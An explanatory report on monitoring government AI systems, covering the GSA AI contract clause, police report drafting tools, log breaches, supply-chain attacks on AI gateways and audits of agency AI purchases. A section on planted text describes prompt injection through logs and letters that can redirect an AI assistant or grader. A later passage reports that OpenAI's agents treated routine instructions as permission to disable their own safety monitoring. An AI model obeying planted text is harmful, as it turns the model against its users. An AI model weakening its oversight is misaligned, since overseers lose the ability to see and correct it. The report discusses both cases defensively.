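The draft also required vendors to provide tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data. Another provision let agencies export conversation histories and uploaded documents in open formats. With both, an agency could have built its own archive and linked it to its case files.

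The same trade group, then called the Coalition for Government Procurement, objected in the spring. Its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that language models are probabilistic, so contractors can't document the exact reasoning behind each output as they could with rule-based software. The group asked for an exemption from the requirements to summarize steps and give reasons for routing.

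It was right about the model's internal reasoning, but many of the steps in the March draft happen outside the model. Ordinary software searches the benefit rules and runs the income lookup, and it can record both steps even if no one can explain how the model reached its answer.

Vendors have a stronger objection to disclosing routing reasons. A vendor may have sent a request to another model because that model was cheaper or because a server was full, and it has a commercial interest in keeping this private. An agency that knows exactly which model answered can usually investigate a decision without knowing why the vendor chose that model.

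The June draft still required some disclosure of intermediate steps, and the coalition replied that most contractors could not compel their suppliers to provide it. Will's account of the final clause does not mention step summaries, routing reasons or retrieved sources. An agency that needs these records should list them in its own order instead of relying on the standard clause.

### Letting vendor staff see failures

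Under the March draft's eyes-off rule, vendor staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The vendor had to log and justify each access and let the government see the log.

The coalition called this a paradox, because contractors would be responsible for a system's performance without being able to examine its failures. Support staff can hardly help a user if they can't see the conversation that went wrong, and privacy limits slowed Anthropic's repairs in 2025. But the March draft allowed access that was strictly necessary for the service, and an agency can remove the claimant's name from a failed conversation and send it to the vendor.

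The coalition considered the logging requirement reasonable in principle but warned that it might generate "massive audit trails". If eyes-off handling works, the log of human access should be quite short. For example, if vendor staff opened 20 of the agency's requests a day, the log would have 7,300 entries a year, and an auditor could check a sample of them in a day or two. A log with millions of entries would mean that vendor staff were reading government data on a large scale, which the agency would want to know.

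The final clause allows cloud hosts and companies that provide technical support, security or maintenance to access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This limits their access, but the benefits agency can't tell from the clause alone who opened a file, so its contract should also include the access log.

### What counts as "government usage context"

Vendors collect technical data such as response times and token counts to keep their services running. The March and June drafts excluded such data from government ownership if it contained no "government usage context". Neither draft defined the phrase, so vendors could not be sure which of their performance records the government would own.

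The final clause defines it. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, a record or a set of records has government usage context if it meets two conditions:

1. It exists because the government used the model under the contract.
2. It shows how government bodies operate, or gives someone reasonable grounds for an important conclusion about activities, workloads, priorities or methods that the government has not made public.

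Jessica Tillipman, who heads procurement law studies at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test at the July session. Her version also applied where someone could draw the conclusion even though no single record revealed it. The final definition covers this by including records "in the aggregate".

Suppose the benefits agency quietly begins to investigate a chain of care homes. For two weeks, one regional office sends the assistant five times its normal number of requests, nearly all in the evening and with long attachments. An outsider would learn nothing from a single token count, but could see from two weeks of counts, broken down by office and hour, that something unusual was happening there. The whole set would therefore probably qualify.

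The definition makes the line clearer, but vendors still have to judge what someone could infer from a combination of records. In August, the coalition asked for contractors to keep telemetry, security logs and usage metrics that contain no government data. The final clause partly meets this request by excluding "technical system-level generated information" from the government's data outputs. A vendor could reduce the remaining risk by counting errors per server instead of per customer. Its engineers could still find a faulty server, but they would not see how busy each government office was.

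The definition gives an agency no obvious reason to withhold records from its own auditors or from a claimant, because the clause sets duties for contractors. Tillipman told Will that it "helps clarify the line" but that much work remained.

### The right to test and the right to suspend

In March, the GSA reserved the right to test the system, as configured for government users, at any time with its own benchmarks. Vendors had to provide the interfaces for this, and the government did not have to disclose its questions or methods. Under the final clause, the government can still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The benefits agency could therefore run its settled claims through the assistant every week without negotiating each test.

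Civil-society groups wanted government data protected and models tested for bias, but worried about political tests. The March draft required AI to follow "unbiased AI principles", which banned responses that favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined three other organisations in objecting to these principles. The final clause drops most of that language and calls for vendors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

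In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) collected reactions to the change. Tillipman, whose reaction gave the piece its title, said the original requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another objector, thought the shorter version reduced the opportunity for political misuse but did not eliminate it.

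Their concern is the criteria, which an agency can publish without revealing its test questions. The benefits agency could announce that it measures wrong approvals, wrong referrals and differences between language groups, and that it will act if any of these exceeds a stated level. A vendor that fails would know which criterion it had failed, and a court could check whether the agency had applied its own standard.

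The agency would need such a standard even more because it can now suspend a model "at any time", whereas both drafts had linked suspension to performance problems. The broader right helps an agency that sees strange results but hasn't yet found the cause. It also lets officials pressure a vendor over matters unrelated to performance. An agency that depends on the assistant might rarely use this right, since officers would have to handle 10,000 claims a day without help.

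### Notice of model changes

The final clause requires a contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails, or degrades performance or truthfulness. In the March draft, which contained nearly the same duty, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. If the benefits agency learned of a bad update a week after it took effect, the assistant would already have handled 70,000 claims.

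The contractor also decides whether a change makes the system worse. If a new version wrongly approves fewer claims but wrongly refers that many more, the contractor might see nothing to report, even though thousands of claimants would wait longer for their money.

In March, the GSA had also asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one, and to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider. With a month of parallel access, the benefits agency could have run its test claims on both models and objected before the switch. Will reports only the seven-day notice from the final clause. Parallel access would be well worth negotiating for in a contract for benefit decisions.

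### Suppliers that the contractor can't control

The coalition's main objection to the June draft was that most contractors that sell AI to the government don't develop the underlying model. An integrator can't make a developer reveal how its model works, and it can't stop the developer's staff from reading prompts if the developer's standard terms allow it.

The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms between the contractor and the government. But it can't change the integrator's agreement with a developer that hasn't accepted the clause, so the integrator could breach its government contract because of something only the developer controls. The coalition proposed a safe harbour that would protect contractors from liability if a model provider refused to cooperate. It also asked that contractors be required to make only "commercially reasonable efforts" to get information they need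 from a model provider.

The June draft tried to solve this by passing the duties down the whole supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that these duties reached companies that might not be party to the government's contract. The problem was especially clear for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so the developer may have no contract with the integrator and may not know that an agency uses its model. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, called these flow-down duties unworkable and asked for phased implementation (PSC, 2026).

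Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data rather than who created the model, and the GSA largely adopted this approach. Under the final clause, the duties extend to subcontractors that both handle government data and work on the model's design, development, deployment, operation or monitoring. A company that published the model's weights but never sees a prompt would not normally be covered.

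The change is fair to open-weight developers, but it leaves a gap in monitoring. Suppose a developer delivers a closed model to a government cloud region and has no access to requests after that. If the developer later finds that the model misreads handwritten figures, it may have no duty under the clause to tell anyone. The contractor remains responsible for compliance but can report only the faults it knows about. The integrator should therefore get a separate promise from the developer to report known faults.

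A contractor can use flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and documented checks on its suppliers to demonstrate compliance. These documents are useful if the agency ends up in court against the contractor, but they don't show which model processed a particular claim.

### Trade secrets and system instructions

The coalition said that commercial developers generally don't reveal their models' internals or testing frameworks. The March draft had called for existing documentation on a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", with confidentiality protections. The June exemption for trade secrets therefore excluded information that the government had already offered to keep private.

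A developer has good reason to protect its weights and training methods, but the trace of a claim doesn't include them. Most of the trace is the agency's own material: a payslip, an extract from the housing rules, a database result and a recommendation. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold any of these.

System prompts are a harder case because an integrator may have spent months refining them and may use much of the same text for other customers. The June draft counted system prompts as government data, and the coalition feared that contractors would lose ownership of general-purpose methods for writing prompts and retrieving documents. The final clause protects a contractor's material if it predates the contract or if the contractor developed it independently.

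An agency can investigate a decision without owning the instructions if it can read the version in force at the time. The contract could let the integrator keep ownership, require it to archive every version, and allow the agency and a tribunal to inspect the text in confidence. A claimant might still object that the tribunal relied on a document the claimant could not see.

### The Army's command prototype

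In September 2025, the US Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo about an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Army wants NGC2 to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared software and data. Anduril, a defence technology company, was leading the work under a contract worth about $100 million, with Palantir, Microsoft and others as partners.

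Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the memo in October. Chiulli judged the prototype very high risk and wrote that "we cannot see what users are doing". The memo also warned that the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could access all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and no log tracked what they did.

Anduril replied that the memo's description of the programme was out of date. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing security problems.

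These statements are compatible with the memo. A team can fix a prototype within weeks, and one company's platform can be sound while the assembled system still lacks a log of its users. But logging that begins in October can't show who opened a classified file in August, so the later fix would not have helped the Army investigate a leak from the early prototype.

The records did not exist, so a contractual right to inspect them would have been useless. The memo did not accuse the companies of hiding records from the Army. Prototype teams often postpone logging so they can show working features quickly, which is reasonable when the data is invented. An agency can protect itself by requiring access controls and user logs before anyone connects the system to real data.

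### The missing first draft of a police report

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that uses a language model to draft police reports from body camera audio. An officer then edits and signs the report. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticised Axon because Draft One did not keep the original draft.

Suppose a signed report states that a man "reached towards his waistband", but the video doesn't clearly show this. Either the model invented the phrase and the officer missed the error, or the officer added it and has to explain why. The final report looks the same in both cases, so an officer whose account turned out to be false could blame the software.

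EFF quoted an Axon product manager as saying that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", to avoid creating more "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors often have to disclose material that could help the defence, which may include an early draft that differs from the signed report.

Axon replied that Draft One follows normal police practice, in which departments keep the approved report but not the edits that led to it. The company said officers must review and approve every report and remain responsible for its content. It also pointed to an audit trail that records when someone uses Draft One.

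The comparison with normal practice is only partly convincing. When an officer writes a report alone, every draft has the same author, so the final version shows what that officer was prepared to sign. With Draft One, the first draft is the only direct record of what the model contributed, and an audit trail showing that an officer used the tool can't replace it. Keeping first drafts would also be cheap, since 100,000 of them at 3 KB each would take up 300 MB.

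California settled the matter for its police with Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Since January 2026, a police agency that uses AI to write a report must disclose this in the report and keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio it processed.

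The law also partly addresses the worry about disclosure by providing that an AI draft is not the officer's own statement. A defence lawyer can still compare the draft with the final report, but can't treat the model's mistake as something the officer said. But the minimum audit trail doesn't include the model's version or instructions. If Axon's model began to invent details after an update, a Californian department could see the errors in its stored drafts but might not be able to connect them to the update.

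### Objections that better design can meet

If a vendor would still object to a record that cost nothing to make and that only its intended reader could open, the vendor has an interest that better software can't protect.

Many of the complaints about the GSA clause would disappear under those conditions. Contractors worried about the effort of logging, but automatic instrumentation can do most of it. They also worried that support staff can't see failures, but an agency can release selected conversations. To protect a developer's trade secrets, an assessor trusted by both sides could examine the system and report only the answer to a specific question. These solutions would still be a burden, more so for a small integrator than a large one, but both sides could accept them without giving up anything they value.

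Agencies and vendors have a real conflict over who is responsible for upstream developers. If a developer changes its model without notice and the assistant wrongly rejects thousands of claims, the contractor carries much of the risk under the final clause. The coalition's safe harbour would have moved that risk to the agency, and through the agency to taxpayers and claimants. More logging would help establish what happened, but the contract still has to determine who bears the loss.

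Agencies and developers also disagree about when to retire old models. A developer saves money by retiring a model quickly, because running two versions ties up expensive chips. An agency wants to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. They can settle this by agreeing on a price for the overlap, and an agency that won't pay should expect shorter notice.

The hardest conflicts arise when the agency would prefer not to have a record. Police departments were Axon's customers, and a missing draft spared both them and prosecutors awkward questions. The defendant needed the draft but had no part in the contract. The benefits agency could be in the same position, since the trace of the 3 March claim shows that its own database team caused the overpayment. The agency and the integrator could save themselves trouble by agreeing to delete such traces after 30 days. A claimant has no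 part in that negotiation, so the protection has to come from legislation, as it did in California, or from a court.

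## What security and privacy risks does monitoring create?

Monitoring creates a second copy of sensitive material and gives monitoring software and support staff wide access to the systems they watch. Intruders can exploit either. For example, a trace that shows why a housing claim went wrong may also contain the household's payslip and the officer's name, so an agency that keeps such traces must protect them as carefully as its case files. Most defences remove detail or limit who can read it, which can also hide faults from the agency.

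### Logs that collect everything

An officer at the hypothetical benefits agency can open only one office's files, but the claims assistant's log holds text from every office. Engineers may give the log looser access rules because they think of it as technical data. An intruder could copy a year of traces, about 180 GB, in an hour over a 400-megabit connection.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left such a log open to the internet. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz found the database, which had no password, within minutes of starting to look. One table contained more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats and API keys (the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves), all in plain text. The table had a column for span names, so this was ordinary telemetry that any AI service might collect. Visitors also had full control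 of the database, so they could probably have changed the records. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

In February 2026, an AI agent run by the security firm CodeWall broke into the consulting firm McKinsey's internal chatbot platform without any credentials, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. In less than two hours it reached 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. It could also rewrite 95 of the platform's system prompts. An intruder with the same access at the benefits agency could read old claims and change how the assistant handles new ones, which is a good reason to keep logs and instructions in separate databases.

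Logs can also record secrets by accident. LiteLLM (2026) makes gateway software that passes requests to many companies' language models. In March it reported that if a customer's safety filter returned the whole request, the software logged it, including any API keys. The keys appeared in OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the telemetry could read them.

Official files may end up in a log that the agency doesn't control. According to a January 2026 report in the AI Incident Database, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of CISA, had put official files into the public version of ChatGPT. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default but had made an exception. The Department of Homeland Security's own chatbot, DHSChat, keeps prompts and documents on federal networks, so the vendor doesn't hold them, but the department must still protect them.

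An agency can safely leave API keys out of its logs, because nobody needs a key's value to check a decision. Claimants' text is harder to redact. Suppose each claim contains five names, addresses or account numbers, and redaction software finds 99% of them. The software would still leave 500 identifiers in the log every day. If the agency removes all numbers to be safe, it also removes the income figures, and nobody can tell from the trace whether the model misread a payslip. A better rule would replace each name with a label such as "partner" and keep the amounts.

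### What metadata reveals

A log with no names or text can still identify people. Suppose the benefits agency keeps only the office, the hour, the type of claim and the claimant's language. With 20 offices, 10 opening hours, 3 claim types and 5 languages, there are 3,000 possible combinations. If the day's 10,000 claims fall evenly across them, the chance that a given claim shares its combination with no other is

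(1 − 1/3,000)^9,999 ≈ 3.6%

About 360 claimants a day would have a combination of details in the log that no one else shares that day. Someone who saw a neighbour enter the office, and knew the hour, might be able to look up the result. If the log records the minute instead of the hour, there are 180,000 possible combinations, and about 95% of claims are unique. Speakers of a rare language are more likely to be identifiable than these averages suggest.

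A log of police searches can reveal who the police are investigating. Flock Safety sells US police departments cameras that use AI to read number plates, and its audit logs record who searched for which plate. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, a handful of departments released these logs in response to public records requests without removing the plates. A website called HaveIBeenFlocked collected more than 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches. The logs covered searches by thousands of departments, so one department's mistake exposed other departments' investigations.

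The logs listed the searching agency, the officer's name, the time, the licence plate and a reason. A suspect who saw them could learn that the police were looking for a car, and other readers could mistake an innocent driver for a criminal. The city of Santa Cruz ended its contract with Flock over concerns about data access and misuse, according to the OECD's *Flock AI Surveillance Data Leak Exposes Millions, Triggers Privacy Backlash* (2026).

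The response also made the police harder to monitor. Flock severely limited the information in its audit logs. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to give vaguer reasons for their searches. If the reason field says only "investigation", an auditor can't tell a search for a stolen car from an officer's search for a former partner.

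Flock could have protected the plates in public copies by replacing each one with a keyed pseudonym, a code calculated from the plate and a secret key. The same plate always gives the same code, so the public could still see that one officer had searched for one car 40 times. An ordinary hash would not be safe enough, because plates, like short log entries, are easy to guess. The benefits agency would have the same problem with eight-digit case numbers, because an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million of them in about a minute.

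Pseudonyms would also prevent drivers from looking up their own plates, which was the point of HaveIBeenFlocked. Drivers would have to ask someone who held the key. Anyone who knew the exact time of one search could still identify the car's code and find the other searches for that car. The police could limit this by using a new key for each month's release, but then outsiders could not follow a pattern across months.

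Account data can also help an attacker. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a breach at Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website. The attacker took some users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation identifiers, but no prompts or replies. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI warned customers that criminals might use the details to write convincing phishing messages. For a government agency, the same details could show which employees manage its AI account.

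OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. A vendor can still learn which pages cause trouble by counting visits itself, without names or email addresses, and lose very little useful information. The GSA's definition of "government usage context" covers some of this data when a contractor holds it, but doesn't prevent an agency from releasing its own logs by mistake.

### Monitoring tools as a way in

Rao and colleagues note that the many components of an AI system, such as cloud servers, tools and classifiers, combine with users' interactions to form a large attack surface. Monitoring tools add to it because they need access to whatever they monitor. A tool may hold accounts on hundreds of machines and have permission to send data out through the firewall. An attacker who takes over the tool gets all of that access.

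The best-known example is Orion, network monitoring software from SolarWinds. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. SolarWinds began sending out the updates in March, but nobody discovered the operation until December.

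AI gateways, such as the one the benefits agency might use to count its requests, are a similar target. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that these services hold many API keys and cloud credentials in one place, so a break-in at one can give an attacker access to many other systems.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM's gateway twice in 2026. On 24 March, two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces them to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used while preparing releases. Customers who ran the official packaged version were not affected because it locked its components to specific versions.

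The second attack began with a mistake in May, when the company published a master key in a public code repository, as Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key, Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. In October, an attacker used the key to get into an internal tool and steal access to LiteLLM's code. On 21 October, the company's own release system built, signed and published a version that stole credentials.

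That version was on the main Python download site for about two hours, and Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of victims was probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was using stolen credentials to find out which of Amazon's AI models they could reach.

Checking signatures would not have protected customers in October, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the bad version. Waiting a week before installing updates would have avoided both attacks, but not the one on Orion, and would delay urgent security fixes. The benefits agency could make stolen credentials less useful by giving the gateway keys that expire quickly and work for only one model. It could also let the gateway connect only to the addresses it needs, making it harder for malware to send the keys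 elsewhere. None of these measures would change which fields are logged.

An outside monitoring service raises the same problem. Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI, discovered in May 2026 that hackers had entered one of its cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the company told customers to replace the API keys they had stored with it. A customer who sent Braintrust only traces and kept its keys elsewhere would have had fewer keys to replace.

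Monitoring can also take down a service without any attacker. In September 2026, a step that masked credentials in LiteLLM's records of failed requests made those records roughly double in size with every retry. During an outage of another component, one process at a customer grew to 61 GB of memory, and the customer's platform went down. In April, a lost database connection could freeze LiteLLM's gateway for 30 to 120 seconds. Automatic health checks got no reply, so they treated the gateway as dead and restarted it. An agency should test its redaction and health checks while other parts of the system are failing.

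Responding to these cases by monitoring much less would be a mistake. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) describes an intrusion into the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which combines services from four providers. Reuters had reported that hackers reached its control plane, the software that administers the rest. The Air Force found them during an upgrade, although they had entered earlier in the year. "They had no way to even track the incident properly," said Nicolas Chaillan, the service's former chief software officer. Chaillan left in 2021, so he may not know its current logging well, and he has criticised the Air Force since. But the fact that the Air Force found the intrusion only during an upgrade suggests that its alarms weren't working.

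### Text planted in logs

Agencies can use language models to search logs and grade decisions, but a model may treat text in a log as an instruction, because it receives both its instructions and the material it should analyse as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the two. An attacker who can add text to a log may therefore be able to influence the model that reads it later.

*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes such a flaw in a Google assistant that analyses customers' logs. When a user asked about a log that contained planted text, the assistant could misuse connected services or show the user a convincing phishing link. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity. Its report *The Trifecta* covers this flaw and two others in Google's Gemini products, all since fixed. Tenable showed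 that such an attack could work, but did not show that anyone had used it against a customer.

Google changed both what the assistant could read and what it could do. Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* reports that the company rolled back vulnerable models, stopped Cloud Assist from displaying malicious links and added more layers of protection.

At the benefits agency, a claimant's letter would reach both the claims assistant and the AI grader that checks its work. Text planted in the letter could fool the grader weeks later, even if it had no effect on the assistant. The agency can limit the damage by giving the grader no tools and accepting only "right" or "wrong" as its answer. The worst result is then a wrong grade, and the officers' random rechecks would catch some of those. But without tools, the grader can't look up a household's income,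 so it will miss some errors that a grader with access to that data would find.

Deleting suspicious text before the grader sees it could destroy the only evidence of an attack. The agency should keep the original and give the grader a cleaned copy. It should also prevent the grader and the model it monitors from changing the log.

### The Pentagon's digital escorts

When monitoring finds a fault, the people who know how to fix it may work for a vendor, possibly abroad. Giving them access to the system or its logs opens another route for outsiders. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, as ProPublica revealed in 2025. Department rules barred foreign engineers from direct access, so Microsoft paired them with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. A support session worked like this:

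1. An engineer in China took on a request for technical support.
2. An escort in the United States joined the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer sent the escort commands, for example to install an update or review logs.
4. The escort entered them into the government's system.

At one contractor, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these interactions a month. A job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. One escort told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the commands are malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful instead.

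ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement to attack the government. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it trained the escorts. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the scheme, called the remaining risk minimal, citing audit logs and other safeguards, but a log of commands is useful only if someone who understands the commands reads it.

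In July 2025, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud systems. ProPublica reports that new Pentagon rules issued in September allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to understand the technology they supervise. Audit logs must identify the escort and the person supervised, give their countries of origin, and record the commands they run and the settings they change. A law signed in December bans anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the systems. According to ProPublica, it also required the defence secretary to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years.

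These rules cover only the Pentagon. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar escort arrangement in its cloud for civilian agencies.

The ban on certain countries solves only part of the problem, since an engineer in Ohio could also send a malicious script to an escort who can't read it. Requiring qualified escorts addresses this more directly. The new logs are also an improvement, but a record that someone ran "fix_servers.sh" doesn't show what the script did, so the agency should keep a copy of the script too.

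Keeping outsiders away slows repairs. Erickson said that only the people who work on a service know how to fix some of its faults. The benefits agency could often avoid a live session by sending the developer a failed request with the names replaced. If that isn't enough, the developer could write a diagnostic script for the agency's own engineers to read and run. Eyes-off handling should apply to whatever the script sends back.

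### Officers and claimants in the logs

An AI system's logs also record what its users do. They can show that an officer accepted a recommendation after nine seconds, and a manager may want to rank officers by that time. Officers who know about the ranking can leave each claim open for a minute before clicking "accept". The agency could then no longer use the times to judge whether officers read the recommendations. To reduce this risk, it could report the times by team and allow access to an individual officer's record only for a stated reason, such as suspected misuse. The system should log each such access.

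Officers' conversations with chatbots may also become public, depending on the state. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that when officials use a chatbot for their work, the prompts and outputs are subject to North Carolina's public records law. In Pennsylvania, the broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. WPSU (2026) reports that the governor's office refused, calling the chats personal working notes and internal deliberations. According to the report, the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed, though its ruling doesn't exempt every chat log.

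*GovChat* used records requests to collect 3,216 government chatbot conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions. About a fifth of the conversations concerned policy analysis, and 19% of the legal citations the chatbots generated contained errors. The public would be much less likely to learn of such mistakes if every state treated the logs as private notes.

Releasing a whole log would expose too much. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that the city of Everett in Washington State released employees' ChatGPT histories but redacted details of an active police investigation and computer code for tracking homeless encampments. Redacting logs this way seems better than exempting all of them from disclosure, though someone has to read the conversations before release.

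Claimants have less choice than officers about appearing in a log. Their letters may also mention a former partner, a sick child or a landlord who has never dealt with the agency. Once the log exists, fraud investigators may ask to search it, which would turn records kept to check the assistant into a tool for investigating claimants. The agency should decide how the log may be used before it starts recording. It also shouldn't cite privacy to refuse claimants their own traces, since it can remove other people's details and hand over the rest.

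### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it does well | What it leaves exposed | What the agency loses sight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Limits the damage from any breach | Whatever the agency still records | Anything it later wishes it had kept |
| Redaction | Makes it safer to share individual records | Missed names and revealing combinations of details | Errors that involve the removed text |
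| Encryption with split keys | Protects stored text from thieves and a single dishonest insider | Text before encryption, and any readable metadata | Old text, until enough keyholders agree to open it |
| Separate log custody | Stops an intruder in the main system from deleting the evidence | The custodian's own systems | Very little |
| One-way transfer | Blocks commands sent back over the monitoring link | Secrets in the data that crosses | Details that the receiver can't ask for |
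| Aggregate reports | Allows the agency to share trends | Small groups, unless the agency adds further protection | Individual cases and rare faults |

Separate custody, in which a second organisation keeps a copy of the logs, gives the most protection for the least loss. That copy can be used to restore an entry someone has changed, whereas tamper-evident logs can only reveal the change. The monitored system should also have no way to switch off the recording. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that in two cases OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

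The custodian doesn't need to be able to read the claims. With split keys, several parties must cooperate to decrypt them. Suppose the key is the number 20. The agency picks a random number, say 7, and calculates three shares:

- the agency gets 20 + 7 = 27
- the audit office gets 20 + 2 · 7 = 34
- the tribunal gets 20 + 3 · 7 = 41

The agency then destroys the original key and the random number. Any two parties can recover the key together. For example, the audit office and the tribunal subtract 34 from 41 to get the random number, 7, then subtract 2 · 7 from 34 to get the key, 20. One party alone can't do this, because many combinations of key and random number would produce its share. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

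A separate key for each claim would let the tribunal open the 3 March trace without exposing anyone else's. At 32 bytes each, a year of keys takes up about 117 MB. But analysts can't easily search encrypted text for routine monitoring. If an analyst thinks of a new check in September, two keyholders must agree to open thousands of old claims. The agency should therefore calculate its regular measures before it encrypts the text, and arrange in advance for officers to open a random sample.

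One-way transfer suits isolated networks. A device called a data diode has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so data can't flow back. If a classified network sends its logs out through a diode, an outside attacker can't use that link to send commands in, but any secrets in the logs still get out. Sending logs from a less secret network to a more secret one avoids this problem because the more secret network only receives data.

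The receiver also can't request a lost message again. The sender can transmit everything twice and number the messages to reveal gaps. If the link loses one message in 1,000 at random, both copies of a message are lost only once in a million. An investigator who wants more detail still has to visit the isolated site.

An agency can share aggregate reports more freely, but subtracting one count from another can sometimes reveal information about individuals. If 212 people in a region received disability benefits and 211 of them live outside one village, the village has exactly one recipient. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each published count. The strength of the protection depends on a parameter, ε, because adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5.

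With the usual noise for that setting, a published count is within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. For 2,000 daily referrals, an error of 6 is 0.3%, and a jump to 3,500 would still be obvious. But if an office normally has four wrong recommendations a day, the noise could hide a doubling. An outside body that wants to check small offices or minority-language claimants therefore needs access to the underlying cases, under conditions that the agency can enforce.

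## Do agencies monitor in practice, and what happens after an alarm?

Some agencies monitor their AI systems, but the public evidence can't show how many do it well. In the US, that evidence consists mainly of a few audits and inventories in which agencies describe their own systems. Both contain far more about whether a monitoring process exists than about what anyone did after an alarm.

### Thirteen AI purchases

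The closest look at individual systems is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions at the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA). They analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the results can't show how common a problem is across government. The audit was also about buying AI, and testing was only one of six problem areas.

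FEMA ran two of the 13 systems. One used generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. FEMA was short of time, so it bought this system through an existing contract, under which it couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

The other FEMA system looked for damaged buildings in aerial images. Officials noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor feedback but kept no record of it. FEMA then decided to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, so a team at the next disaster could have relied on the model without learning of the weakness their colleagues had noticed. A one-page list of known errors would have prevented this. Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired both systems.

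The Pentagon's Maven programme uses AI to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The Pentagon started it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and they are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. Without such terms, an agency can still count a model's errors, but it has little it can enforce against the vendor when there are too many.

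The GSA provided the audit's best example of repeated testing. Its USAi platform gives agencies access to chat models from several companies. GSA officials told the auditors that they run a set of performance tests on leading models and compare the results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. GAO reports no scores and no case in which a bad result led the GSA to withdraw a model. An agency that used USAi to summarise claimants' letters would still have to check the summaries, because general tests don't cover its letters.

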